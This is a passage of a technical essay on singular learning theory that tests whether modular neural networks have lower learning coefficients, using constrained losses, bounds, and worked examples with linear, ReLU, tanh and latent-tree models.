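A mediating variable can produce a cross with one axis in each module. Let module 1 compute an activation v = a·x₁ that its own output does not use. Module 2 outputs c·x₂ + d·w·v, where w is a cross weight with a fixed nonzero value. In the reference network c = 1 and both a and d are zero. Changing a alone changes v, but module 2 multiplies v by d, which is zero. Changing d alone also has no effect, because v is zero. Changing both adds d·w·a·x₁ to the output. If the two inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, the loss is

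(c − 1)² + w²a²d²

The possible values of a and d now form a cross, so the two parameters have one degree of freedom between them instead of the two they would have with w = 0.

To find the directions that cannot interact in this way, Bushnaq and colleagues look at where module 1 connects to the rest of the network, which is at its inputs, its outputs and the mediating variables. If a change to module 1's parameters leaves the outputs and every mediating variable the same on all training inputs, module 2 receives exactly what it received before, so the change cannot affect which directions are free in module 2. A direction that is free inside module 1 but changes a mediating variable may affect them.

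Some mediating variables remove no free directions from module 1. If module 2 reads module 1's final output, for example, every free direction of module 1 already keeps that output the same. The coupling removes free directions when module 2 reads internal values that module 1 can change without changing its output, such as the scale of a hidden activation.

### The constrained loss

To count only the directions that carry the guarantee, Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty to module 1's loss for any change in its mediating variables:

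L₁,C(θ₁) = L₁(θ₁) + (1/n) · Σᵢ Σₓ (vᵢ(θ₁*, x) − vᵢ(θ₁, x))²

The sums run over the m mediating variables and the n training inputs, and θ₁* is module 1's setting in the reference network. (The printed formula has v₁ in every term, but the surrounding text makes clear that each variable gets its own term.) This is the constrained loss, which is zero only where module 1 reproduces both its outputs and its mediating variables.

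The penalty is never negative, so the constrained loss is at least L₁, and its learning coefficient λ₁,C is at least λ₁. The two coefficients are equal when module 1's outputs already determine the mediating variables.

Bushnaq and colleagues then state that the coupled network, with the cross weights fixed at their reference values, has an effective parameter count of 2(λ₁,C + λ₂). λ₂ is the learning coefficient of module 2's own loss, computed with the mediating variables at their reference values.

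How much λ₁,C exceeds λ₁ depends on how many ways module 1 could have changed its mediating variables. A single variable can remove many free directions, because it has a value for every training input and all of these values have to stay the same. Suppose module 1 has ten inputs and two hidden activations, h₁ and h₂, each a weighted sum of the inputs, and outputs b₁h₁ + b₂h₂, for a total of 22 parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent over the training data, keeping the output the same fixes ten numbers, one coefficient per input, so 12 directions are free. If module 2 reads h₁, all ten weights into h₁ also have to keep their values, and only two free directions remain. If module 2 also reads h₂, and h₁ and h₂ are not proportional, no free directions remain.

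Reading h₁ therefore removes ten free directions, and reading h₂ as well removes two more. Bushnaq and colleagues expect a connection through a single variable to raise the effective parameter count only slightly, but here λ₁,C is twice λ₁, and module 1's effective parameter count rises from 10 to 20. They also say that more mediating variables should generically leave fewer free directions if the variables are approximately independent. The number of mediating variables is at best a rough guide to how many free directions are lost, because the number each variable removes depends on how much freedom module 1 had in computing it and on what the other variables already fix.

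When the minima form a smooth surface, each direction that completely stops being free adds 1/2 to λ. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) applies the same count to a small network trained to compress six inputs into two hidden units and then reconstruct them. A solution that represents five of the inputs has λ = 7, and one that represents all six has λ = 8.5. The difference is 1.5 because representing the sixth input fixes two weights and a bias that were free before, and each adds 1/2.

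### A network with three parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues do not work through a specific network at this point in their argument, but three parameters are enough to check it. Let

y₁ = b·a·x₁ and y₂ = c·x₂ + w·a·x₁

Module 1 contains a and b, and module 2 contains c. Module 2 reads the mediating variable v = a·x₁ through the cross weight w, which keeps a fixed value. (If w could vary too, there would be a fourth parameter and the count would change.) The inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, and in the reference network a, b and c all equal 1. Then the behavioral loss is

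(ab − 1)² + (c − 1)² + w²(a − 1)²

With w = 0, the last term disappears. The minima are the points with c = 1 and b = 1/a, which form a smooth curve. One direction is free, in which a rises as b falls. The Hessian has rank 2, so λ = 1.

With any other w, the loss is zero only at a = b = c = 1. Raising a now increases the contribution of x₁ to y₂, and changing c can't cancel the increase because c multiplies x₂, which is independent of x₁. The Hessian has rank 3, so λ = 3/2 and no direction is free.

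When a ranges from 1/2 to 2 and w = 0, the volume of parameters with loss below ε is about 4.36·ε. With w = 1, it is about 4.19·ε^(3/2) for small ε. The uncoupled network therefore has about ten times as much low-loss volume at a cutoff of 0.01, and about a hundred times as much at 0.0001. A smaller nonzero w gives the same λ, but the difference in volume appears only at smaller cutoffs.

The constrained loss of module 1, (ab − 1)² + (a − 1)², is zero only at a = b = 1. It has λ₁,C = 1, up from λ₁ = 1/2 without the constraint. Module 2's own loss, (c − 1)², has λ₂ = 1/2. The sum λ₁,C + λ₂ = 3/2 agrees with the direct calculation.

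### Why the sum is only an upper bound

The agreement fails if module 2 can compensate for a change in the mediating variable. Keep y₁ = b·a·x₁ and let module 2 output

y₂ = d·w·a·x₁

where d is a parameter of module 2 and w is again fixed and nonzero. With a = b = d = 1 in the reference network, the loss is

(ab − 1)² + w²(ad − 1)²

The minima are the points with b = d = 1/a, which form a smooth curve. The Hessian has rank 2 there, so λ = 1. The constrained loss of module 1 is the same as before, so λ₁,C = 1, and module 2's own loss w²(d − 1)² has λ₂ = 1/2. The sum is 3/2, so the formula gives an effective parameter count of 3, but the true count is 2.

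The formula misses the direction in which a rises while b and d both fall. This direction changes the mediating variable, so the constrained loss does not count it as free, but the fall in d cancels the change before it reaches the output. Bushnaq and colleagues are right that every direction left free by the constrained loss is also free in the full loss. But other directions can be free as well, so the sum is only an upper bound on λ.

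They do not derive this bound, but it follows in a few steps. Let D be the average squared change in the mediating variables, so that L₁,C = L₁ + D. Module 2's output can change because its own parameters differ or because it receives different mediating variables. Assume that module 2 is locally Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in what it reads changes its output by at most K times as much, for some constant K. The mediating variables then contribute an average squared change of at most K²D. The square of a sum of two changes is at most twice the sum of their squares, so

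L ≤ L₁ + 2K²D + 2L₂ ≤ C·(L₁,C + L₂)

where C is the larger of 2 and 2K². L₁,C and L₂ depend on separate parameters, so this bound on the loss carries over to λ, as it did for two modules that add into one output:

λ ≤ λ₁,C + λ₂

Yoshida and Watanabe (2023), in *Upper Bound of Real Log Canonical Threshold of Tensor Decomposition*, use the same technique on a model that approximates a three-way table of numbers by a sum of products. They bound the squared error by the sum of two parts, one for the products needed to reproduce the true table and one for the surplus products. The two parts share no parameters, so the sum of their learning coefficients is an upper bound on λ for the whole model.

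The upper bound covers linear, ReLU and tanh modules because they are all locally Lipschitz, although the true λ depends on the activation function. A unit whose output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold is not Lipschitz there. For modules that read from each other, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a second constrained loss for module 2. The upper bound extends to this case if we apply the same steps one layer at a time.

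There is also a lower bound. Take any setting of module 1 near the reference whose own loss is below ε. Module 2 still has to produce the right output from whatever it receives. If the Hessian of L₂ has rank r₂, there are r₂ independent directions in which module 2's parameters have a margin of only about √ε. When module 2 is smooth, the low-loss volume of the whole network is therefore at most a constant times V₁(ε)·ε^(r₂/2), where V₁ is the volume for module 1's own loss. This gives λ ≥ λ₁ + r₂/2. If L₂ is quadratic in every direction that leaves its minima, then r₂/2 = λ₂, and

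λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ λ ≤ λ₁,C + λ₂

Coupling therefore raises λ by between zero and λ₁,C − λ₁, compared with a network in which module 2 receives the same mediating variables from a frozen copy of module 1. Of the two small networks, the one with c has the maximum increase, while the one with d has no increase because d can absorb any change in a.

The frozen copy is not the same as having no connection, because module 2 loses some freedom of its own when its output has to depend on v in a particular way. To see this, give module 2 two layers, y₂ = d·(e·x₂ + w·a·x₁), with all four parameters equal to 1 in the reference network. The loss is

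(ab − 1)² + (de − 1)² + w²(ad − 1)²

With w = 0, each module can rescale its hidden activation independently, so there are two free directions and λ = 1. With w ≠ 0, the modules must rescale their hidden activations together. This leaves one free direction, in which a and e increase while b and d decrease, and λ = 3/2. The constrained loss gives a sum of 2 here, which would leave no free directions.

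| Module 2's output, with y₁ = b·a·x₁ | λ₁ + λ₂ | True λ | λ₁,C + λ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| c·x₂ + w·a·x₁ | 1 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| d·w·a·x₁ | 1 | 1 | 3/2 |
| d·(e·x₂ + w·a·x₁) | 3/2 | 3/2 | 2 |

In a ReLU network, module 2 can often compensate for a change in the scale of a mediating variable. Suppose only one hidden unit in module 2 reads v. If v doubles, the output stays the same if the unit's other incoming weights and its bias also double and its outgoing weights halve. If v instead starts to respond to a different mixture of inputs, as h₁ would after most changes to its ten weights, module 2 usually cannot recover the old mixture from v alone.

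Whether module 2 can compensate also depends on the data. The network with c reaches the upper bound because x₁ and x₂ are independent. If x₂ always equals x₁, then y₂ is (c + w·a)·x₁, so lowering c can compensate for raising a, and λ falls from 3/2 to 1. The same cancellation makes the sum rule fail for two modules that add into one output.

### All else equal

The bounds compare networks that compute the same mediating variables. A realistic alternative to a coupled network is one in which module 2 computes what it needs itself instead of using module 1's variables. The "all else equal" condition in Bushnaq and colleagues' claim does not hold between these two networks.

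The age and mood modules from the discussion of the sum rule, which both need a face detector with 50 effective parameters, show how much this matters. Suppose the age module stores the face's position as two numbers, which its next layer reads through adjustable weights and biases. The module can replace these numbers with any two independent linear combinations of them, plus constants, and the next layer can undo the change. This gives six free directions, four from the combinations and two from the constants. Suppose also that no other change to the two numbers leaves the reported age the same.

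If the mood module reads the two numbers through fixed cross weights, the constrained loss adds at most six effective parameters to the age module. A second face detector would add 50. The coupled network therefore has at least 44 fewer effective parameters, though this advantage could disappear if the parameters that the second detector would have used still added that many while idle, or if the mood module needed that many more to read the position. By this count, a network has more free directions when its modules share a result through a few variables than when each module computes the result itself.

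By the same count, modules can also share too much. If the mood module instead read all the intermediate activations that the age module uses to find the face, the constrained loss would fix every one of them, and this could remove more free directions than a second face detector would.

All of these calculations also hold the cross weights fixed, although these weights are trainable parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that changing them could open additional free directions, which might interact with those inside the modules. Because they have not characterized these directions, they do not conclude that networks with more separate modules reliably have lower effective parameter counts. They consider it possible that most tasks have many more non-modular than modular solutions, and that the solution with the lowest loss and the lowest count is typically not modular. Their only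 counterargument is that they know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks should have an advantage of their own.

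## What happens when the weights between modules can vary

In a dense layer, every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, so many of the weights run between modules. These cross weights make up half of the layer's weights when there are two modules of equal size, and 90% when there are ten. The formula 2(λ₁,C + λ₂) leaves out all the cross weights because it holds them at their reference values. It leaves them out even when the two modules have no connection at all. Their cross weights are then zero in the reference network, but can still vary when we measure the volume around it.

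### An adjustable connection

The smallest coupled network shows how much this can matter. It was

y₁ = b·a·x₁ and y₂ = c·x₂ + w·a·x₁

with a, b and c equal to 1 in the reference network. With w fixed, λ was 1 for w = 0 and 3/2 for any other value. Now let w vary too, and write w* for its reference value. The behavioral loss becomes

(ab − 1)² + (c − 1)² + (wa − w*)²

The minima form a smooth curve given by b = 1/a, c = 1 and w = w*/a. The Hessian has rank 3 on this curve, so λ = 3/2. This is true for every w*, including zero, so the disconnected network no longer has a lower λ than the connected one.

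Both networks have λ = 3/2, but for different reasons. In the disconnected network, moving w away from zero makes y₂ depend on x₁, and no other parameter can cancel that dependence. The data therefore determine w as well, which raises λ from 1 to 3/2. In the connected network, making w adjustable leaves λ unchanged because it restores the free direction inside module 1 that the connection had blocked. When a rises, w can fall so that w·a stays the same.

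The volumes are also equal. If a ranges from 1/2 to 2 and the ranges of the other parameters are wide enough, the volume with loss below ε is 2π·ε^(3/2) for every w*. (For a fixed a, the low-loss set is a ball in the coordinates ab, c and wa, and its size does not depend on w*.) The disconnected network had about a hundred times as much low-loss volume at a cutoff of 0.0001 when w was fixed, but it has no advantage at any cutoff when w can vary.

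Giving module 2 a second layer doesn't change this. For y₂ = d·(e·x₂ + w·a·x₁) with w fixed, λ was 1 without the connection and 3/2 with it. When w varies, λ is 3/2 in both cases.

### How much the cross weights can add

There is a general upper bound on what the cross weights contribute. Let q be the number of cross weights, and let λ_R be the learning coefficient with all of them held at their reference values. Call the corresponding loss L_R. If the network is locally Lipschitz, moving the cross weights by a total distance Δ changes the output by at most K·Δ for some constant K. The same inequality as in the bound with the constrained loss then gives

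L ≤ 2·L_R + 2K²·Δ²

The first term depends only on the parameters inside the modules, and the second only on the cross weights. The second is a sum of q squares, with a learning coefficient of q/2. The sum rule then gives

λ ≤ λ_R + q/2

Each cross weight adds at most one effective parameter. Watanabe's older bound, which Kurumadani restates, is a special case of this one. If fixing q parameters at their reference values keeps the loss at zero whatever values the others take, then λ_R = 0 and λ ≤ q/2.

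The disconnected version of the small network reaches the bound, since 1 + 1/2 = 3/2. The connected version has λ = 3/2, below its bound of 2. λ can even fall when a fixed parameter is allowed to vary. For example, the loss (z − x² − y² − t²)² has λ = 3/4 when z is held at zero and λ = 1/2 when z varies.

For a large network, the bound rules out very little. If two layers of 200 units are split into two modules, each with 100 units per layer, then 20,000 of the 40,000 weights between the layers are cross weights, and the bound allows up to 20,000 extra effective parameters. The cross weights could add most of that to a modular solution and much less to a coupled one, and the difference could easily exceed what the modular solution gained inside its modules.

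The Hessian gives a better estimate for a modular solution. Bushnaq and colleagues write the gradient of the output with respect to a weight as the product of the activation that the weight multiplies and the sensitivity of the output to the input of the unit that the weight feeds into. For a cross weight from module 1 to module 2, the activation depends on x₁ and the sensitivity on x₂. Suppose module 1 has k₁ linearly independent activations in that layer, module 2 has k₂ linearly independent sensitivities, and every combination of x₁ and x₂ occurs in the data. The products then give k₁·k₂ independent ways to change the output, regardless of the number of cross weights.

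Module 2's own weights can't reproduce these changes, because module 2 does not receive x₁. The exception is a constant part of an activation, which acts like a bias. So if each module has 100 units but carries only ten independent variables, the 10,000 cross weights in one direction add about 100 effective parameters. If each module carries 100 independent variables, they add the full 10,000. Cross weights in other layers can overlap with these, since several of them may change the output in the same way.

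By this estimate, the penalty for unused cross weights depends on how many variables each module carries. A coupled solution is also penalized for its cross weights, and the estimate does not give the difference between the two penalties.

### Linear networks as an exact test

That difference is known exactly for linear networks, whose units output only a weighted sum of their inputs. A two-layer linear network computes y = B·A·x, where A and B are weight matrices. The network just multiplies x by the matrix B·A, but many pairs A and B give the same product. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression. Aoyagi and Watanabe found its learning coefficient in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation* (2005), and Aoyagi extended the result to any number of layers in 2024. Aoyagi's *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025)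 restates the general formula and adds biases.

The formula depends on the layer widths and on the rank r of the matrix that the reference network computes. The rank is the number of independent weighted sums of the inputs that reach the output, so it counts the variables that the network passes on. For M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs, λ is the sum of two parts:

- The first part is r(M + N − r)/2, half the number of values needed to specify an M × N matrix of rank r.
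- The second part is the learning coefficient of a smaller linear network with widths M − r, H − r and N − r whose reference output is zero. It is the price of the capacity that the network does not use.

When all three widths equal d, this becomes

λ = r(2d − r)/2 + 3(d − r)²/8

with an extra 1/8 if d − r is odd. In that case the multiplicity is 2, and otherwise it is 1. A network with 10 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs has 200 weights:

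| Rank of the map | λ | Effective parameter count | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 75 | 125 |
| 2 | 42 | 84 | 116 |
| 3 | 44 | 88 | 112 |
| 6 | 48 | 96 | 104 |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

Two published checks support the formula. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) applies it to a network with 3 inputs, 3 hidden units, 4 outputs and rank 3, where λ is 6, and reports a numerical estimate of 6.329. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, built random deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters and estimated λ by sampling parameters around a solution. Their estimates closely matched the theoretical values. They note that the formula gives the global learning coefficient, the smallest value over all solutions, while they measured the local one at a randomly chosen solution. They expected the two to be close but were not certain.

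The number of zero eigenvalues of the Hessian doesn't determine λ. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) derives exact formulas for the Hessian rank of deep linear networks. In the 10-10-10 network with rank 2, at a solution where A and B also have rank 2, the Hessian rank is 36. Half of that rank contributes 18 to λ. The other 24 come from directions in which the Hessian is zero but the loss rises like a fourth power or sets of solutions cross. From the Hessian alone, λ could be anywhere between 18 and 59.

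### Blocks do not matter, rank does

The network can be split into two modules, each with five inputs, five hidden units and five outputs. If the modules are separate, the matrix the network computes is block-diagonal, with a 5 × 5 block for each module and zeros elsewhere. The formula for λ depends on this matrix only through its rank, so λ is the same as for any dense matrix of equal rank.

We can also show this without the formula, and for every solution, not just the most degenerate one. Suppose T and T′ are two matrices with the same rank. Then T′ = P·T·Q for some invertible matrices P and Q. If A and B are weights with B·A = T, then A·Q and P·B are weights that compute T′. This pairs every solution for T with a solution for T′. It also pairs the networks near them. If one network has error E, its partner has error P·E·Q, so their losses differ by at most a constant factor. Each solution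 therefore has the same local learning coefficient as its partner. If T is block-diagonal and T′ is dense, this means that separating the modules does not lower the coefficient.

The same holds for two solutions that compute the same matrix. If a network's weights are divided into two blocks, multiplying A by an invertible 10 × 10 matrix G and B by G⁻¹ can make every hidden unit mix both modules, but it leaves B·A and λ unchanged. In a linear network, modular weights are one choice of coordinates for the hidden layer.

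Passing on few variables lowers λ, even in a dense network. Two separate modules, each passing on all five of its variables, have rank 10 and λ = 50. A dense network that mixes all ten inputs into two variables has λ = 42, which is 16 fewer effective parameters.

This also determines how much a coupling raises λ. Two separate modules that each pass on one variable have rank 2 and λ = 42. If module 2's outputs also read the variable that module 1 already passes on, the rank and λ stay the same. If they instead read a new weighted sum of module 1's inputs and write it in a new direction, the rank rises to 3 and λ to 44. The densest possible connection from module 1 to module 2 raises the rank to 6 and λ to 48. So a coupling through few variables raises λ less than one through many, as Bushnaq and colleagues expected, but a coupling through a variable that module 1 already passes on doesn't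 raise λ at all.

These comparisons are between networks that compute different functions, whereas training selects among solutions to the same task. Two solutions to the same task can be compared when the reference output is zero. The first has A = B = 0, so its hidden layer carries no variables, and its λ is 37.5. The second has an invertible A and B = 0, so its hidden layer carries all ten variables but the second layer doesn't use them. Its λ is 50 because any change to B changes the output. Both networks give the same output on every input, but the one that carries fewer variables is more degenerate.

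Depth increases this preference. A single weight matrix has λ = 50 for every rank. With two layers, λ is 42 for rank 2 and 50 for rank 10. With three layers, it is 39.5 for rank 2 and 50 for rank 10. Biases don't affect the comparison. Aoyagi shows that adding them to every layer raises λ by half the number of outputs, because the output biases can absorb changes in the hidden biases.

### The 2-2-2 network

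The smallest linear network with two modules has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. Four of its eight weights are cross weights, two in each layer. Let the reference network copy each input to its own output.

With the cross weights held at zero, each module is a product of two weights, and the loss is (a₁b₁ − 1)² + (a₂b₂ − 1)². Each term contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ = 1. In the full network, λ = 2, because the data determine all four entries of the output matrix and the remaining four directions only recombine the two hidden units. The upper bound is 1 + 4/2 = 3, so the true value lies halfway between the bound and the value with the cross weights fixed. Of the four directions that the cross weights add, two are free, because a cross weight in the first layer can cancel one in the second.

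Suppose instead that the second output of the reference network also takes input from the first hidden unit, with weight 1. With the cross weights fixed, the loss gains the term (a₁ − 1)², and λ rises from 1 to 3/2. In the full network, λ is still 2 because the output matrix still has rank 2.

The same thing happens at larger sizes. Two separate 5-5-5 modules of full rank have λ = 25 when the cross weights are fixed at zero, and a fixed connection between them raises this value. In the full 10-10-10 network, λ is 50 whether or not the modules are connected. Letting the 100 cross weights vary adds 50 effective parameters to the separate modules and fewer to the connected ones, so the separate modules lose their advantage.

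Linear networks are the hardest test for the claim about modules, since their linearity allows hidden units to be mixed without changing the function. ReLU units can't be mixed this way, except in special cases. The linear result still shows that the calculation with fixed cross weights does not settle the comparison, because for linear networks it wrongly gives the modular network an advantage.

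### Links through hidden variables

Absent connections do have an advantage in a family of statistical models whose parts are joined through hidden variables. *Marginal likelihood and model selection for Gaussian latent tree and forest models* (Drton, Lin and colleagues, 2014) computes the exact learning coefficients for these models. The paper defines the learning coefficient λ as twice the usual value, so its values are effective parameter counts.

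A Gaussian latent tree is a diagram without loops. The observed variables are at its leaves, the ends of its branches, and the hidden variables are at the branching points. Each link has a correlation between −1 and 1, and the correlation between two observed variables is the product of the correlations along the path between them. The parameters are one variance per observed variable and one correlation per link. A latent forest is a set of these trees with no links between them.

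In a tree with four observed variables, variables 1 and 2 are linked to a hidden variable a, variables 3 and 4 are linked to a hidden variable b, and a is linked to b. The four variances and five links give nine parameters. If all the correlations are nonzero, the data determine every parameter up to a few sign changes, and the effective parameter count is 9.

Now suppose that variables 1 and 2 are correlated and so are 3 and 4, but the two pairs are independent. This is a model with two modules and one possible link between them, whose true value is zero. If the link is held at zero, the effective parameter count is 6, made up of four variances and one product of correlations for each pair. If the link can vary, the count rises to 7, the largest increase the upper bound allows.

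So an adjustable link leaves the independent pairs with an effective count of 7, while the connected pairs have 9. The advantage of separation survives. In λ the comparison with the linear networks looks like this:

| Model | Fixed link, absent | Fixed link, present | Adjustable link, absent | Adjustable link, present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ = b·a·x₁, y₂ = c·x₂ + w·a·x₁ | 1 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
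| 2-2-2 linear network | 1 | 3/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tree with two pairs | 3 | 4 | 7/2 | 9/2 |

Unlike the cross weight w in the small network, which had to correct only one number, the tree's link cannot undo the changes inside the modules. When the pairs are independent, the data determine only the product of the correlations that link variables 1 and 2 to a, so we can double one and halve the other. When a is linked to b, doubling the first correlation also doubles the correlation between variables 1 and 3, and halving the second halves the correlation between variables 2 and 3. The link between a and b multiplies both by the same factor, so it cannot reverse both changes.

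A dense layer has a separate cross weight for each activation that one module reads from another. These weights can undo any change that only recombines the activations linearly. Decoupling keeps its advantage when module 1 has free directions that change its activations in ways the cross weights can't undo.

### What an absent link costs

Drton and colleagues give a rule for the effective parameter count of any latent tree or forest. They delete every link that has to be zero given the data's true correlations, along with any hidden variable left with no links, but keep all observed variables. The effective parameter count is the dimension of the model for the remaining forest, plus half a parameter for each end of a deleted link still attached to that forest. Each deleted link therefore adds 1, 1/2 or 0 to the count.

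In the tree with four observed variables, suppose that only variables 1 and 2 are correlated. Then the links from b to a, 3 and 4 are deleted, along with b itself. The remaining forest has dimension 5. Each of the three deleted links has one end left, at a, 3 or 4, and adds 1/2. The count is therefore 6.5, compared with 9 for the connected tree.

Three absent links add 3/2 to the effective parameter count 2λ here, instead of 3, because every correlation that has to be zero contains a product of at least two of them. Any one link can therefore vary as long as the other two are zero. Near the point where all three are zero, the loss behaves like w₁²w₂² + w₁²w₃² + w₂²w₃², which has λ = 3/4.

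The number of effective parameters an unused connection adds therefore depends on how many places it touches the modules. A tree of hidden variables between two modules could contain dozens of links, but if all of them are unused and the tree touches the modules at only two places, it adds one effective parameter, the same as a direct link between those places. By contrast, unused cross weights in a dense layer run directly between activations, and each can add as much as one effective parameter.

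An absent connection sometimes adds little low-loss volume. If two observed variables are linked only through one hidden variable, the model has four parameters (two variances and two links), and the data determine three numbers. The effective parameter count is 3 whether or not the observed variables are correlated, but the multiplicity is 1 when they are correlated and 2 when they are independent. Independence therefore increases the low-loss volume only by a factor that grows like log(1/ε).

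Drton and colleagues used the rule to decide which links a set of data supports. The standard Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalizes a model by half of log n for each parameter, where n is the number of data points. The exact penalty is lower when some links are unused, but it depends on which links are truly absent, which is what the data are being used to determine. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) describes the same circularity for reduced-rank regression, where λ depends on the unknown rank. It proposes a "singular BIC", which averages over the possible answers.

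In one simulation, the true model was a tree with five observed variables, one of which was independent of the rest. The full tree has 12 parameters, and the smallest correct forest has 10. By the rule, the full tree has an effective count of 11 on these data, so BIC's penalty for it is too large by half of log n. Drton and colleagues drew 100 data sets at each of several sample sizes and used BIC and the singular BIC to choose among 34 forests. BIC tended to pick forests that were too small to contain the true distribution and never picked the full tree. At 75 data points, the singular BIC already chose the smallest correct forest more often than any other. With 10 or 11 observed variables, the singular BIC was better at small sample sizes, and BIC was slightly better at very large ones.

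The latent tree results don't carry over directly to neural networks, because the connected and disconnected trees describe different data. If variables 1 and 2 are correlated and so are 3 and 4, any nonzero link between a and b makes the two pairs correlated with each other, so no tree with such a link can exactly fit data in which the pairs are independent.

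## Nonlinear couplings

Most of the argument, including the sum rule and the upper bound λ ≤ λ₁,C + λ₂, holds for ReLU and tanh modules as well as for linear ones.

In linear networks, a cross weight can always undo a change inside module 1, but in nonlinear networks it may not be able to. Nonlinearity also affects how far we can trust the Hessian, which describes the network by a linear approximation around the reference parameters.

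### The 2022 argument about features

In August 2022, Bushnaq and two co-authors made the first version of the argument by expanding the loss around a network that fits its training data perfectly and keeping only the second-order terms. As with the behavioral loss, each entry of the Hessian is then a sum, over the training inputs, of products of two derivatives of the output. The three authors treated each derivative, viewed as a function of the input, as a "feature" of the network. This makes the Hessian a table of inner products between features, and the minimum is broad when the network has few independent features or when its features are small.

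Their example is a model with the output Θ₀ + Θ₁x + Θ₂cos(x), whose features are 1, x and cos(x). If the training set contains only the inputs −π and π, cos(x) is −1 on both, so the features 1 and cos(x) are proportional and the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. Raising Θ₀ and Θ₂ by the same amount leaves both outputs unchanged. With a third training input at 0, where cos(x) is 1, the features are linearly independent and the loss has no flat direction.

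Bushnaq and his co-authors hoped to build a measure of modularity on these independent features, but acknowledged that beyond second order the features of different layers no longer combine linearly, so one cannot treat them as a single set of basis vectors. In the network y = b·a·x, for example, the feature that belongs to a is b·x, which changes when b changes. The difficulty is smaller within one layer, because the next layer receives a weighted sum of that layer's activations.

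Spencer Becker-Kahn, then a scholar in the SERI MATS research training program, raised several objections in comments on the post and in a note published a week later. The derivation treated the output as a single number. With several outputs, the Hessian also contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and these drop out only in special cases such as squared error. The example model was linear in its parameters, so its features did not depend on them, unlike those of a neural network. The post defined "feature" only as an entry of the gradient, and Becker-Kahn did not see how this matched the features interpretability researchers look for.

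Becker-Kahn's broadest objection was that the calculation used no facts about neural networks and would hold for almost any smooth function, so it was unlikely to lead to significant results unless it took into account the layers, the activation functions or how training works.

In 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues included the layers and the activation functions. They allowed several outputs, used squared error, and split each derivative into an activation and a sensitivity, the same split that gave the estimate for unused cross weights. A linear dependence among activations gives directions along which the loss stays constant at any distance, because the next layer's input does not change. A linear dependence among sensitivities guarantees only zero eigenvalues of the Hessian. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that higher-order terms can still raise the loss along those directions.

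Suppose a unit squares its input and has ten incoming weights, all zero in the reference network. The derivative of its output with respect to its input is then zero, so the Hessian is zero for all ten weights. But the output grows like the square of the weights and the loss like their fourth power, which gives λ = 10/4. The ten weights therefore count as five effective parameters, rather than the zero implied by the Hessian.

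### Links through ReLU and tanh

To see when a cross weight can undo a change inside module 1, take the smallest coupled network again and pass its link through a function φ:

y₁ = b·a·x₁ and y₂ = c·x₂ + w·φ(a·x₁)

In the reference network a, b and c equal 1 and w equals w*. All four can vary. Since x₂ has mean zero and is independent of x₁, the behavioral loss is

(ab − 1)² + (c − 1)² + average of (w·φ(a·x₁) − w*·φ(x₁))²

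When φ is the identity, the last term is (wa − w*)², as before, and λ is 3/2 with or without the link.

A ReLU gives the same result. For positive a, φ(a·x₁) equals a·φ(x₁), so the last term is (wa − w*)² times the average of φ(x₁)², a positive constant that does not affect λ. The coupled and uncoupled networks again both have λ = 3/2. Among continuous functions φ, w can undo every change in a only if φ is a multiple of some fixed power of |x| on each side of zero. The identity, the ReLU and the squaring function all have this form.

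The tie no longer holds when φ is tanh. If w* = 0, the last term is w² times the average of tanh²(a·x₁). For a near 1, this average lies between two positive constants, so the loss is comparable to (ab − 1)² + (c − 1)² + w². So λ = 3/2, and a can still increase as b decreases, keeping ab = 1.

If w* is not zero, a small change in w changes y₂ by a multiple of tanh(x₁), and a small change in a changes it by a multiple of x₁·tanh′(x₁). These two functions are not proportional, so no change in w cancels a change in a. As a result, y₁ and y₂ stay the same only if no parameter changes. The Hessian has rank 4 and λ = 2. The network therefore has one more effective parameter with the link than without it, even though w can vary.

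In this example w can cancel most of the effect of a, which makes the difference hard to detect at large cutoffs. If x₁ is normally distributed with variance 1, the best adjustment of w removes about 78% of the average squared change in y₂. With w* = 1 and a between 1/2 and 2, the uncoupled network has about 20 times as much low-loss volume at a cutoff of 0.0001 and about 200 times as much at 0.000001. If x₁ has a standard deviation of only 0.1, tanh is almost a straight line over the data, so the link behaves like a linear one at a cutoff of 0.0001 even though λ is still 2.

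The advantage also depends on where the tanh is applied. Above, module 1 used a·x₁ directly, so a and b could trade off. If module 1's output also passes through the tanh unit, so that y₁ = b·tanh(a·x₁), a and b cannot trade off even without a link. All four parameters are then determined in both networks and both have λ = 2, so the advantage disappears.

For a ReLU, the tie depends on the threshold staying at zero. Add a trainable bias β inside the ReLU and a trainable bias d to the output y₂:

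y₂ = c·x₂ + d + w·ReLU(a·x₁ + β)

If w* = 0, then β is free and λ = 2. If w* is not zero, neither w nor d can undo a shift in the position of the kink. The only free direction then rescales a and β together while w and b compensate, so λ = 5/2. With the identity in place of the ReLU, d can absorb a change in β, and both networks have λ = 2. Real ReLU units usually have biases, so in this respect they are closer to the tanh link than to the linear one.

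| Link, with w free | λ, link absent | λ, link present |
|---|---|---|
| w·a·x₁ | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| w·ReLU(a·x₁) | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| w·tanh(a·x₁) | 3/2 | 2 |
| w·tanh(a·x₁), with y₁ = b·tanh(a·x₁) | 2 | 2 |
| w·(a·x₁ + β) + d | 2 | 2 |
| w·ReLU(a·x₁ + β) + d | 2 | 5/2 |

As with the linear networks, each row compares networks that compute different functions. To compare two solutions to the same task, give module 2 a spare tanh unit:

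y₂ = c·x₂ + w·tanh(a·x₁) + u·tanh(e·x₁)

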